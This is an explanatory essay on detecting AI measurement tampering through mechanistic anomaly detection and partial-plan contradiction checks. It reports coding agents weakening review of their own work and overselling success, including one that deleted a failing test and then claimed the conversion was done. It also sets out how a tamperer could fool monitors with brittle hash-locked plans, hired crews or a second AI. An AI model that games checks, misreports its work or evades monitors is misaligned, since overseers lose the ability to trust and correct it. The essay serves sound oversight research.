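The honest samples that the filter removes would also be alike, because they would tend to be new solutions. If the filter reliably discards these, training rewards the AI only for old ones. Roger and colleagues discuss a similar error, in which the AI gets a low reward for correct code that looks wrong when tested. They aren't very worried about it, because it encourages the AI to write code that both works and looks right. That is less reassuring when a detector of new mechanisms determines what looks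 right, since the AI may then learn to avoid new solutions even when they are better. Owners who are content with a restricted AI may tolerate this, but it defeats the purpose for anyone who wants a cure for an untreatable cancer. Training against the detector might also teach the AI to tamper in ways that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues couldn't test for that because they used fixed datasets, but they list it as a question for future work.

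Live actions are different because both kinds of error can do serious harm. In training, Roger and colleagues accept some tampering, provided the detector learns from its failures and the owners can eventually drive the rate of tampering to zero. A deployed AI might need only one action to do irreversible damage. But blocking an honest action can be just as bad if only that action would have stopped the robber.

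Timing is also a problem, because cameras and meters show the results of an action only after the AI has taken it. That is too late if the action is dangerous enough. Roger and colleagues suggest giving overseers the AI's own predictions of the measurements instead. Because human review is too expensive to apply to everything, they also suggest that a model could predict what the reviewers would conclude about each action. They are unsure how reliable this could be. If the predictions fail mainly when an AI is attempting a takeover, the check adds little. It also can't be better than the review it predicts, so it doesn't help with a defence that the reviewers couldn't judge themselves.

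### False alarm rates in deployed systems

AI developers have begun to publish false alarm rates for their products' safeguards. These safeguards detect known kinds of harm and don't flag mechanisms merely for being new, which is easier than what the vault's detector has to do. The published rates give some idea of what is achievable when a developer can supply examples of what it wants to catch.

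The AI company Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting dangerous help from its Claude models, for example with chemical weapons. They are meant to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, with no statistically significant increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. But according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a refusal rate of 0.38% and a 23% increase in computing costs limited how far the company could deploy the system. At that rate, the system could wrongly refuse up to 3,800 of every million requests.

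The second version is much better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger set of classifiers. Because an alarm only leads to a closer look, the developers can let the probe flag more harmless exchanges than they could if each alarm meant a refusal. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic says it requires about 1% more computation. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the safeguard and found one serious vulnerability.

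A rate of 0.05% is 500 false alarms per million, which is excellent for a consumer product. But in the example with 10 cases of tampering a day, the rate would have to be 50 times lower for half the alarms to be real. If the vault's detector had a 0.05% rate, about one alarm in fifty would be real. Anthropic also trained its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block, but the vault's owners have no such examples of the tampering they fear.

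Checking in stages can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example with 10,000 false alarms a day, a second detector that wrongly confirmed one in a thousand of them would leave 10. This works if the two detectors make mistakes on different cases, and Anthropic reports that its probe and its external classifiers complement each other in this way. But if both stages flag whatever is new, both will flag the new defence, and the second stage removes no false alarms. The second stage has to use evidence of tampering other than novelty.

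OpenAI uses even more stages to monitor AI agents inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, all before any human response. People therefore don't have to read every alarm from the detector that uses the least compute. But when a plan is unfamiliar and no person can judge it, the later stages also have to provide the understanding that people lack.

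Some published alarm rates are higher. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Users reported that this could happen on the first turn. The 5% figure includes justified alarms as well as mistaken ones, and it counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries. It does show how many alarms a developer may accept. At the upper limit, a million sessions would produce 50,000 interventions, which is manageable if they are automatic but not feasible if a person has to review each one.

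The calculation also depends on how common misbehaviour is, and some kinds are far more common than 10 in a million. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. Language models graded the transcripts against detailed rubrics, which Zhang's team had refined especially to avoid false positives in severe cases. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of overselling success. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the integration tests. In Transluce's own sessions, the two rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

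If 2% of sessions involved tampering, even the crude detector from the earlier example would be useful. In 10,000 sessions it would raise 198 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be real. If only 0.1% did, it would raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. The owners therefore can't judge a detector by its error rates alone, and a developer who makes tampering rarer also makes each alarm less likely to be real.

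Zhang's figures cover misbehaviour that a model could recognise by reading the transcript. To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. A human reviewer could confirm most of these in a few minutes, much as Xu's procedure requires. The rates don't measure how often agents tamper without leaving anything suspicious in the transcript, which is the kind of tampering the vault's owners would need an alarm for.

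## Explaining only the step from outcome to observation

The vault's owners don't mind how the diamond stays safe, as long as the camera shows a diamond because there is one. In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu says that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be there "for any reason". Likewise, an AI may protect the people the diamond stands for with a new kind of meteor shield or a long military campaign, provided that they look healthy on the instruments because they are healthy. A detector that checked only the step from outcome to observation would let a new defence through without anyone having to review a plan they couldn't follow.

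### What the comparison leaves out

Xu divides the system into three consecutive parts. A policy proposes an action, a predictor works out what the cameras will show after that action, and a classifier decides whether the predicted images contain a diamond. He first suggests looking for new mechanisms in all three together. Filan's chess-playing devil is a problem for this approach because the policy has to work out chess moves, which it never did in training. This introduces a new mechanism before the predictor runs.

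Xu next suggests leaving the policy out. The predictor receives the finished action, and the detector tests only whether this action leads to a diamond on camera in the usual way, so it no longer matters how the AI found the action. Filan pointed out that in a network trained as one piece, someone would first have to find where planning ends and evaluation begins, which may be about as hard as finding mechanisms. Xu replied that the evaluator could be a separate model if it judged actions at least as well as the policy did. He had not worked out how to check this, and said he didn't find this hope very plausible.

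Leaving out the planning isn't enough. To predict that the diamond will still be on camera, the predictor has to model the chess game or the building of a wall, so the new mechanism appears again inside the predictor. The owners therefore also need to split the predictor's computation at the point where it has computed whether the diamond is there but not yet what the sensors will show. Only the part after that point has to match the trusted cases, since the earlier part covers the diamond's history, which may be entirely new.

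### Why one sensor is not enough

Nothing in a trained predictor marks that point. In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano first explains why a single sensor isn't enough, then tries to locate the point from the way several sensors agree.

Suppose the owners have only one lamp, which is on when the diamond seems safe. In the trusted cases, nobody came to rob the vault, so the diamond stayed in place, the lens received an image of a diamond, and the lamp was on. Any of the first three steps could be "the normal reason" for the lamp to be on. If the owners choose the absence of robbers, a successful defence counts as abnormal because somebody did come. If they choose the image reaching the lens, a photograph in front of the lens counts as normal. With only the lamp, they have no grounds for choosing the step in between, that the diamond stayed in place, and Christiano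 concludes that the problem doesn't seem fixable with one such sensor.

The limit applies to a sensor that gives a single yes or no. Roger and colleagues note that one video camera may be enough, because a recording contains many bits and a real scene makes them related in particular ways.

### Two sensors and their common cause

Now add a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version of the example, the diamond is in the vault in half of the training cases, and each sensor is on in half of them. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. In fact both are on in 50%. Write *C* for the camera and *P* for the plate, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is

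Cov(*C*, *P*) = E[*CP*] − E[*C*]E[*P*] = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

The diamond accounts for this number. If both sensors depend only on whether the diamond is there, their covariance equals the variance of the diamond's presence, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we trace the two readings back through their causes, the paths first meet at "the diamond is there". The lens is on only one of the paths, and the lock that stopped the robber lies further back than the meeting point. This gives the owners a way to refer to the diamond without describing it or finding it in the network by hand.

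Sensors also go wrong. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each of the two sensors comes on by mistake once in a thousand cases, independently of the other. Both then come on by mistake once in a million cases. A tamperer has to cause this rare combination deliberately.

Christiano keeps the rule about sub-explanations that cover all but a share ε of the good-looking results in training, and adds a second condition. A sub-explanation now has to

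1. account for at least 1 − ε of the joint reading (both sensors on) on the trusted set, and
2. account for the camera being on, and separately for the plate being on, in the new case.

Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the owners look for the one that accounts for the least of the joint reading in the new case. If that sub-explanation leaves too much of the reading unexplained, they treat the case as possible tampering.

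The second condition makes the detector more lenient, because it disqualifies some of the sub-explanations that could have raised an alarm. With only one sensor, the detector would never flag anything, because the joint reading would be the same as the single reading, and any sub-explanation that met the condition would also explain the result.

### How the joint reading can go unexplained

The Alignment Research Center hopes to build explanations that treat two quantities as independent by default and list the exceptions. Leaving out an exception means treating those two quantities as independent. This makes it easier to see how one could explain why the camera is on and why the plate is on without explaining why both are on, an idea that puzzled Filan at first and that Xu agreed sounds absurd.

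Some algebra shows what this could mean in a single case. Let *c* and *p* be the amounts by which the two readings exceed their average of ½. Then

*CP* = ¼ + ½*c* + ½*p* + *cp*

When both sensors are on, *c* and *p* are both ½, and each of the four terms equals ¼. An explanation that covers each sensor separately supplies the first three terms and reaches 0.75. It needs a further item to cover the last term, *cp*, which reflects the sensors being on together. In training, *cp* averages 0.25, nearly all of it because of the diamond. A sub-explanation that left out the diamond's contribution would predict the joint reading in 25% of cases instead of 50%, and would fail the first condition badly. It could leave out simultaneous faults and lose only about a millionth of the joint reading, too little to notice.

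This is only the simplest way to do the accounting, and Christiano doesn't commit to any, but the proposal depends on the choice. If an explanation could first establish that the camera is certainly on and that the plate is certainly on, and then multiply the two probabilities, it would get certainty every time, even for tampering. Xu hopes that the right notion of a mechanism won't force anyone to make that deduction. The central step of the rule depends on such a notion, and no one has yet supplied one.

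Granting that step, this is what a sub-explanation may drop:

| Item in the explanation | Can a sub-explanation drop it? |
|---|---|
| No robbery → diamond safe | No, the trusted cases need it |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Not in a case where the defence saved the diamond |
| Diamond safe → each sensor on | No, the trusted cases need it |
| Diamond safe → both sensors on together | No, the trusted cases need it |
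| Tampering → each sensor on | Not in a case where tampering turned them on |
| Tampering → both sensors on together | Yes |

The clever defence passes because neither sensor reading can be explained without it. Once the explanation includes the defence, it follows that the diamond is safe, and the items that the trusted cases protect explain how that leads to both readings. By contrast, the sub-explanation for a tampered case has to include the tampering with the camera and the tampering with the plate, but it can treat their coincidence as an accident.

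In the two-sensor example, any ε between about one in a million and one half would work. This is a large improvement on the vault with four reasons for a safe-looking diamond, where only an ε between 0.0001 and 0.0004 worked. The defence's share no longer matters, because the explanation has to include the defence again in any case that relies on it.

### What the trusted cases have to contain

That wide range depends on the trusted set. Suppose the diamond is present in a share *s* of the trusted cases and the sensors are accurate. Both sensors are then on in a share *s* of cases, but if they were independent, that share would be *s*². The part of the joint reading that needs a common cause is (*s* − *s*²)/*s* = 1 − *s*. This is 0.5 when the diamond is present in half the trusted cases and 0.001 when it is present in 99.9% of them. In the latter case, at ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation may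 omit the common cause entirely, and the detector would then flag honest cases along with fakes.

If the diamond is there in every trusted case, both lamps are always on and have no covariance. The owners therefore also need trusted cases in which the diamond is gone and both sensors correctly show it. Roger and colleagues built their diamond task this way, with 5,000 trusted examples, half of them negative. Richer sensors would reduce this problem, because two cameras can agree on where the diamond lies or how the light falls on it, and those details vary from case to case even if nobody ever takes the diamond.

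The sensors also have to fail independently. Suppose a power surge turns on both sensors in 1% of cases with no diamond. Surges then account for about 1% of the joint readings. With ε at 0.001, no sub-explanation can leave them out, so an AI that causes a surge gets past the detector. The owners could raise ε to 0.02, and the two-sensor rule would still work, but first they have to know that surges happen.

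The rule as Christiano wrote it also has a gap. It selects sub-explanations from an explanation of the trusted cases, which may not include a defence that played no part in them. If it doesn't, no sub-explanation will account for either sensor in the new case, so the rule will have nothing to select. In the interview, Xu speaks of the mechanisms that the new action itself uses, which suggests adding them to the explanation when the new case arises. That would still require a way to add them without also admitting "tampering turns both sensors on together" as a single new mechanism that can't be split up.

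### Five levers

Xu gives an example small enough to work through completely. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. The AI can set five levers, all initially off, and the predictor takes their positions as its input. If levers 1, 2 and 3 are all on, they build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on the first sensor and lever 5 turns on the second, whatever happens to the diamond. Each lever costs one dollar to turn on.

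Of the 32 possible settings, 11 turn on both sensors. Eight of these have levers 4 and 5 on, and the other three have the wall with at most one of those two levers. A search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors will choose levers 4 and 5, which cost $2, over the wall, which costs $3, and the robber will get the diamond. A random choice among the 11 would lose the diamond seven times out of 11.

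| Levers on | Cost | Diamond | What turns on the sensors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | $2 | stolen | one lever each | reject |
| 1, 2, 3 | $3 | safe | the diamond | accept |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | $4 | safe | the diamond, and lever 4 for the first | accept |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $5 | safe | the diamond, and one lever each | reject |

For the $2 plan, a sub-explanation has to include lever 4 to account for the first sensor and lever 5 to account for the second. It can leave out the fact that the two coincide, since that was hardly ever needed in training, so the joint reading goes unexplained and the rule rejects the plan. For the $3 plan, both readings depend on the wall keeping the diamond in place. A sub-explanation has to include the wall, and the familiar link from the diamond to both sensors then explains the joint reading. The rule accepts this plan even though the AI has never built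 a wall before. The wall is now the cheapest plan that passes, so the owners keep their diamond for one dollar more.

Xu says it doesn't really matter if the AI also turns on levers 4 and 5. The diamond is still safe, but the rule, read strictly, rejects the plan because a sub-explanation can account for each sensor by its lever and leave out both the wall and the coincidence. This false alarm does no harm because an easier honest plan is available. Roger and colleagues excluded similar cases from the test data for their diamond task, in which the diamond is there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. They reasoned that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would each remove the incentive to tamper, even if the two disagreed about such cases.

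### When the AI wants both sensors on

Filan objected that tampering also gives the two readings a common cause. If the AI is very good at achieving its goals, and its goal is to make the vault look undisturbed, we can deduce that the camera will show a diamond and that the plate will register one. Their agreement then no longer looks like a coincidence.

Xu answered that an explanation has to be more detailed. The fact that the AI wants a result doesn't imply that this particular action will produce it, so the explanation has to cover what the action does. The action manipulates one sensor and then the other. The way the levers work supports his answer. Once we know their positions, the AI's intention adds nothing to the prediction, because lever 4 turns on the first sensor no matter who moved it or why.

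Christiano's diagram already contains a common cause of this kind, a robber who tampers with both sensors. A sub-explanation can leave out the robber's influence because it isn't needed to explain the trusted cases. Filan's objection is therefore strongest if the AI was also trying to make the vault look good throughout training. In that case, its intention helped produce the trusted cases, and a sub-explanation may not be able to leave it out.

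Xu admitted that he found this confusing and that it raises the question of how the owners know their trusted set is clean. He suggested starting from a policy with random settings, which couldn't carry out a coordinated hack, and checking that the diamond appears for the same reason under a trained policy as under the random one. He also said the problem is simpler if the model only predicts the results of actions and has no plans of its own. The rule was designed for that setting, though he thought it unrealistic in various cases.

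Even an honest predictor may reason from somebody's goals. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi (2025), who worked on this research at the Alignment Research Center, asks what happens if the AI hires people to do the tampering or builds a second AI for it. He raises the point against a later version of the idea, but it also applies here. A predictor may not know how the hired people will fool each sensor, only that they are competent and have been paid to make everything look right, so both readings follow from one fact. The rule can still drop that fact if nothing like it occurred in training. But if some trusted cases turned out well because a competent guard wanted the vault in order, the predictor may use the same reasoning for the guard and the hired tamperers.

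### A fake with the right look and weight

Christiano suggests testing methods like this one in a simulated grid where a robot pushes rocks of various weights and colours. A diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, and a robber wakes up after 200 steps. In the fakes he describes, diamond-coloured objects end up in front of the cameras, and later a diamond-weight object ends up on the plate. A different object produces each reading, so the two-sensor rule should catch these fakes.

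A single rock with the right colour and weight is harder to catch, and the result depends on how the predictor represents it. If the predictor represents the diamond and the rock separately, the trusted cases can be explained without the rock's joint effect on the sensors, so the rule can drop that effect. But a predictor trained only on colour and weight could do just as well by tracking "an object of this colour and weight on the plate". That description fits both the diamond and the rock, so the paths from the two sensors meet there and the rock passes.

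Some of the Python programs that Roger and colleagues wrote contain fakes of both sorts. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and other lines of code falsify the shine measurement and the printed list of contents, so each measurement comes out right for a different reason. Other programs replace the whole vault with a fake one that has similar properties, so a single object makes several measurements come out right.

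More sensors would help, because a fake has to match every property that the owners measure. Christiano stresses that the real world offers a far richer set of relationships than two lamps do. The owners can also compare readings over time. Pictures taken before and after a swap match for a new reason, as with Christiano's quick robber, even if every reading after the swap comes from a single convincing object.

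### Better cameras and healthier judges

An AI can change the sensors through some harmless actions, for example by keeping the people who watch the camera feeds healthy and alert. Filan imagined two such people reporting whether humanity is flourishing. Their reports might agree more often after the AI had helped them.

For example, if the good outcome occurs half the time and each judge notices it with probability 0.9, each says yes in 45% of cases and both do in 40.5%, a covariance of about 0.20. If the AI then improves the judges' health so that each notices with probability 0.99, both say yes in about 49% of cases and the covariance rises to about 0.245. A detector that monitored the covariance would raise an alarm. The two-sensor rule is less likely to, because it depends on why the judges agree, and they still agree because both see the same outcome.

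Filan also considered a harder case, in which an AI helps the judges talk to each other. Suppose the second judge missed the good outcome and says yes only because the first judge described it. The first judge's report is true, but one judge persuading the other is a new route to agreement, and a sub-explanation can leave it out, so the rule would probably flag the case. The owners might want it flagged, since a judge fooled by the AI could pass on the error in the same way.

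Xu wasn't sure of the answer. His fallback is that people design all the new sensors and the AI only protects them while they work. They could still ask the AI for anything they can specify through the trusted cases. If a strawberry was sometimes in front of them in training, they can ask for another strawberry that appears for the normal reason, and they can ask for a supply of iron in the same way. A better camera is harder to ask for, because no trusted case contains one. Xu didn't think this was clearly a problem.

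If people install a sixth camera themselves, Xu's gradual retraining works well with the two-sensor idea, because the new camera's readings get their meaning from their agreement with those of the first five.

### When the model works out the answer differently

So far, the assumption has been that a single part of the predictor works out whether the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues examine this assumption in an appendix to their paper on measurement tampering. They expect honest measurements to agree because of the same structure that makes them agree in the trusted cases, whereas a tamperer has to reproduce the agreement some other way.

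They illustrate this with an imaginary assistant called Rob the Robot, who understands exactly how the predictor works on trusted cases and knows nothing else. He can answer only questions posed in formal terms, not questions about "the diamond". The owners show him the computation behind the first measurement in a new case and ask him to deduce what the predictor will output for the others. In an honest case, Rob finds the step that determined whether a diamond was there, sees that the answer was yes, and expects the other measurements to be positive. In a tampered case, he sees that the first measurement came about in a strange way and can't predict the others.

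Rob's test is almost the same as Christiano's rule, since both check whether the reason for one reading carries over to the next. It also makes clear that the predictor must first work out whether the diamond is in the vault and then use that one result for every measurement. Roger and colleagues aren't sure that this idea is coherent without further assumptions about how the predictor represents the diamond. They also worry that the predictor might use an entirely different structure in the untrusted cases, leaving no shared step.

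Suppose the predictor tracks the diamond with one part of its network on quiet nights and with another part during something as odd as the devil's chess game. Each part can be perfectly accurate and feed both sensors. But the trusted cases needed only the first part, so a sub-explanation can leave out how the second part makes the sensors agree, and an honest victory at chess is flagged as an anomaly again. If large models handle unfamiliar situations this way, the original problem returns in full.

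Nobody knows how common this shared structure is. Roger and colleagues think that three of their four tasks probably have it, including the diamond programs. They are unsure about the fourth, predicting whether a piece of software will pass its tests. The measurements are the individual test results, and the outcome is whether the software is correct. A model could predict each result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without working out whether the software as a whole is correct. The paths from the tests would then not meet at the outcome the owners care about, which is discouraging because edited software tests are among the most familiar examples of tampering. They still suspect that detecting tampering is notably easier than getting an AI to reveal arbitrary knowledge, but call that view quite speculative.

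### What became of the proposal

Christiano never turned the sketch into a runnable procedure. He wrote in the Alignment Research Center post that whether it works depends on the details of explanation and attribution, and that he and Xu had mostly set it aside until they had those details. It looked plausible to him for one simple kind of explanation, cumulant propagation, which carries means, variances, covariances and similar quantities forward through a network layer by layer. In the post's comments, he said he was more confident in the choice of research direction than in this strategy.

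Ramana Kumar complained in the same thread that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, and Kumar suspected that the definitions ruled this out. Christiano replied that plenty could fail. The notion of an explanation might not work out, the explanations might be impossible to find, or there might be so many sub-explanations that everything sets off an alarm. He also proposed looking directly for a case in which ordinary training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, and no explanation of the proposed kind distinguishes that from the normal reason. Such a case would count against him whatever "knows" means. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely single outcome was that they would get nothing at all, but that if the basic method worked, he expected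 it to work for new situations too.

The methods this proposal relies on have advanced more than the proposal itself. Michael Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center reports that cumulant propagation can now estimate the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than running it on random samples. That result concerns averages across networks with random weights, but the two-sensor rule needs an attribution for one trained network on one input. Winer wrote that he couldn't begin to say how detecting anomalous mechanisms would work, and had the impression that his colleagues couldn't either.

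Experimenters have mostly implemented the rule without its second condition. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) suggests searching for an explanation that works on trusted data but fails on the new input, and flagging the input if one is found. Neither this search nor the method of Keenan and colleagues requires a separate explanation of each sensor, which would protect a new defence from being flagged. Exclusion fine-tuning, a training method from Roger and colleagues, comes closer. They describe it as the simplest attempt to capture the idea of consistent relationships.

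Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) study a related problem outside AI oversight in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*. They model systems in which every quantity has a true value and a recorded one. A faulty gauge changes only the recorded value, while a real disturbance changes the true value and can affect everything that depends on it. If nothing else depends on the quantity, and faults and disturbances produce similar values, the data can't distinguish the two. For quantities that do affect others, they prove that in almost every system of a certain class, one can recover how often each kind of anomaly occurs, given the causal graph and the system's normal behaviour. This closely parallels Christiano's argument that one sensor can't locate the diamond but two might.

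Their method would not protect the vault. It assumes that anomalies are rare and occur independently, so it favours the explanation with the fewest failures. If a pressure gauge and a flow gauge further along the pipe change together, the method treats the pressure change as real. That is sensible in a factory, but if a robber falsified the camera and the plate together, the same reasoning would favour accepting both false readings as real. Christiano's rule might do better, but only because it examines the predictor's computation, where the two false readings may still have separate causes.

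Researchers at the Alignment Research Center turned to another feature of tampering, which is that the sensors disagree when the tampering is incomplete. Matolcsi regards Christiano's two-sensor appendix as a precursor of the proposal based on this feature. He says the team had nothing close to a working algorithm that could use examples to tell honest novelty from tampering.

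## Looking for contradictions that half-finished tampering would leave

A robber who wants to hide a theft from two cameras has to fake both pictures. If he fakes only one, that camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty vault. When a defence is half-finished, the cameras still agree. If the AI locks the door but not the window, the robber takes the diamond and both cameras show that it is gone.

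Matolcsi, who writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, has described how ARC hoped to use this difference. The owners take a plan the AI proposes, leave out some of its steps, and use the predictor to forecast what the cameras would then show. If any partial plan would make the cameras contradict each other, they reject the full plan.

A new mechanism can pass this test. In Filan's example, a devil will spare the diamond if the AI beats him at chess. If the AI stopped playing after ten moves, it would lose, and both cameras would show an empty vault. Because the cameras would agree, the full game passes, even though no trusted case included a game of chess.

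### Two plans with steps missing

Suppose a robber can get in through a door or a window. The honest plan is to lock the door and then the window. The tampering plan is to put a photograph of the diamond in front of camera 1 and then another in front of camera 2. The table gives the pictures on cameras 1 and 2, in that order.

| Steps carried out | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | empty, empty | empty, empty |
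| First only | empty, empty | diamond, empty |
| Second only | empty, empty | empty, diamond |
| Both | diamond, diamond | diamond, diamond |

The two plans look the same on camera if the AI carries out every step of either plan or none at all. They look different only when the AI leaves out a step, and one contradictory row is enough to reject the tampering plan.

The owners still have to know which combinations of readings can occur without tampering. This is easy for two cameras pointed at one diamond but harder for software tests. A half-written sorting program may handle short lists and fail on long ones, so it innocently passes some tests and fails others. Roger and colleagues note that in their own software task, a contradiction between measurements is weak evidence of tampering because honest but incorrect programs produce contradictions too. In their diamond programs, innocent actions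 rarely or never do. The method therefore suits sensors that all measure the same fact.

### Poor execution and near misses

Redwood's 2023 version is looser. Roger and colleagues ask what would happen if the AI carried out its strategy badly, rather than removing particular steps. If the strategy is honest, bad execution mostly makes it more likely that all the measurements come out negative, whereas a badly executed hack is reasonably likely to leave evidence. The measurements might disagree, or the AI might hack both cameras and produce footage that looks fake.

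The owners can't rerun events with a clumsier AI, so they need the predictor to give some probability to people seeing evidence of tampering whenever an action attempts it. Roger and colleagues weren't sure that this idea was fully coherent or how best to use it, but it underlies what they considered their most promising technique, a probe trained on contradictory measurements.

ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses an early form of the idea, from researchers who responded to the original ELK report. A tamperer has to specify somewhere what the camera should show. If that specification were slightly different, nearly the same actions might put something physically impossible on the screen. A person who saw that would know the original plan was suspicious, even without understanding how it worked.

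The same post considers interrupting a plan partway and then running an experiment to see whether anything is wrong. This needs far fewer tests than trying every combination of steps, because a 20-step plan has only 20 points at which to stop before the end. In a 2026 reply under *Returning to ARC*, ARC raised a similar question for the estimators it hopes to build: what would a big investigation find if people shut down all the AI at the most damning moment? ARC said that answering such questions would matter a great deal, but that the approach was still far from foolproof.

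### Asking about plans that nobody will carry out

If the AI wrote its plans in English, the owners could delete half the sentences and give the predictor the rest. Matolcsi considers a harder case, in which the plan is in an internal code that people can't read, so the owners don't know where one step ends and the next begins. He expects that fairly crude deletions and changes might still expose contradictions.

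The predictor also has to give sensible answers about plans unlike any in its training data. ARC describes a similar problem with hypothetical sensors. If a predictor has only received descriptions of sensors that people really installed, and is then given a description of one that doesn't exist, it may infer that something odd is going on with the data instead of predicting what that sensor would have shown. A plan with every other step missing could cause the same problem if the predictor infers from the gaps that someone is running a test.

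A rougher method leaves the plan alone and adds random noise to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers call this fuzzing, or getting the model drunk, and hope the noise will disrupt a carefully coordinated deception before it disrupts everything else. Matolcsi thinks such experiments are very promising, whether the noise is added to the predictor, to the model that proposes actions, or to both.

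The available experiments test whether noise exposes secrets or hidden abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about faked cameras. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Adding noise to a model's weights sometimes improved the scores of sandbagging models, while honest models tended to get worse. The vault's owners want this kind of difference between honest and dishonest models.

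Later results are weaker. In one experiment in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a small language model picked answers by following a square printed next to the correct option in earlier examples. It usually left out the square when asked for its reasons, but mentioned it more often with noise. The same post tested a model that solves mathematics problems well only when given a password. Without the password, noise improved its performance little or not at all. The post describes the overall results as lukewarm. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that noise didn't significantly help auditors with any of three secret-keeping models.

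*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that noise sometimes raised a model's score, but this didn't distinguish a model that was sandbagging from one that did badly only because nobody had yet drawn out its full ability. A noisy vault predictor could similarly get one camera wrong for an honest plan. The owners would need to know how often noise causes contradictions in honest cases before treating a contradiction as evidence of tampering.

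### A million partial plans

Each extra step doubles the number of partial plans, so 20 steps give 1,048,576 combinations. Matolcsi lists this as an objection but isn't very worried about it, because he expects some efficient search to work.

In simple cases, the owners can find such contradictions by leaving out steps of the AI's plan. Suppose the AI fakes the two cameras' pictures in separate steps and has no backups. Leaving out any one of those steps spoils one picture and not the other, so the owners can find a contradiction in a 20-step plan with at most 20 queries. If the AI puts two photographs in front of each camera in case one falls over, the owners have to leave out two steps at a time, but there are only 190 pairs to try.

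A short search also reduces false alarms. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts a contradiction for one in 10,000 partial versions of an honest plan. Checking every combination of 20 steps would then produce about 100 false contradictions per plan, so the owners would reject practically every honest plan. If they checked only the versions that leave out one step, they would reject about one honest plan in 500, which is still too many for an AI that takes a million actions a day.

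### Tampering that fails without a trace

Some tampering has no halfway point. If both cameras record to the same computer, one command might replace both feeds with images of a diamond. Without that command, both would show an empty vault, so the cameras would still agree. But the command may consist of many smaller operations, and dropping one of them might spoil only one feed. Whether the check finds a contradiction then depends on how finely the owners divide the plan, much as the earlier rule depended on how finely they divided mechanisms.

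An AI could also make its plan brittle on purpose. In ARC's extreme example, the AI commits to its next 50,000 actions by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless a hash (a short code computed from the whole sequence) matches one it chose in advance. If someone changes action 34,279, the device stops the AI and no tampering happens. Both cameras then show the theft, just as they would after a failed defence.

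Leaving out more than one step would expose a simple version of this trick, because the cameras contradict each other when the device and one of the two fakes are both missing. But a sequence of 50,000 actions has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the AI could install a second device. ARC also gives a more realistic version with no device to remove. In a chaotic environment, a change at step 17 may alter what is possible at step 140, so the AI has to prepare early for everything it does later, and almost any deletion ruins the plan.

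These cases matter even if such plans are rare to begin with. If owners reject every plan that leaves contradictions, they will choose from the plans that leave none, and those include brittle tampering.

Checking afterwards has a similar weakness. The owners might ask how many steps it would take to undo any tampering and reveal the truth, and treat a vault as suspicious if the number is small. ARC imagines tampering that takes 10*N* + 100 steps to carry out and *N* steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps would reveal it. After 2,100 steps, revealing it would take 200, but faking evidence of tampering in an untouched vault would take only about 100, so the corrupted vault would look safer than the untouched one.

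### Handing the job to someone else

Suppose the AI plans to fake the camera pictures by finding a competent crew and then paying them. If it takes only one of these steps, nobody tampers with the cameras and both cameras show the theft. If it takes both steps, the crew fakes both pictures. The honest plan with the two locks produced the same readings, so the test accepts this plan. The test also accepts a plan in which the AI builds a second AI to do the job.

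One reply is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The full explanation of why both cameras show a diamond should include "the crew will fake camera 1" and "the crew will fake camera 2". Dropping either brings the contradiction back. But as with the two-sensor rule, the predictor may contain only the information that the crew is competent and paid. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi compares this to expecting food on the shelves of a shop. He doesn't know how the food gets there, but he knows that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job.

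He calls such explanations teleological because they explain an event by somebody's goal. Banning them isn't practical, because the world is full of people and organisations with goals. Accepting them without limit would defeat the method, because "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains honest protection and tampering equally well. Matolcsi never found out which of these explanations ARC would allow.

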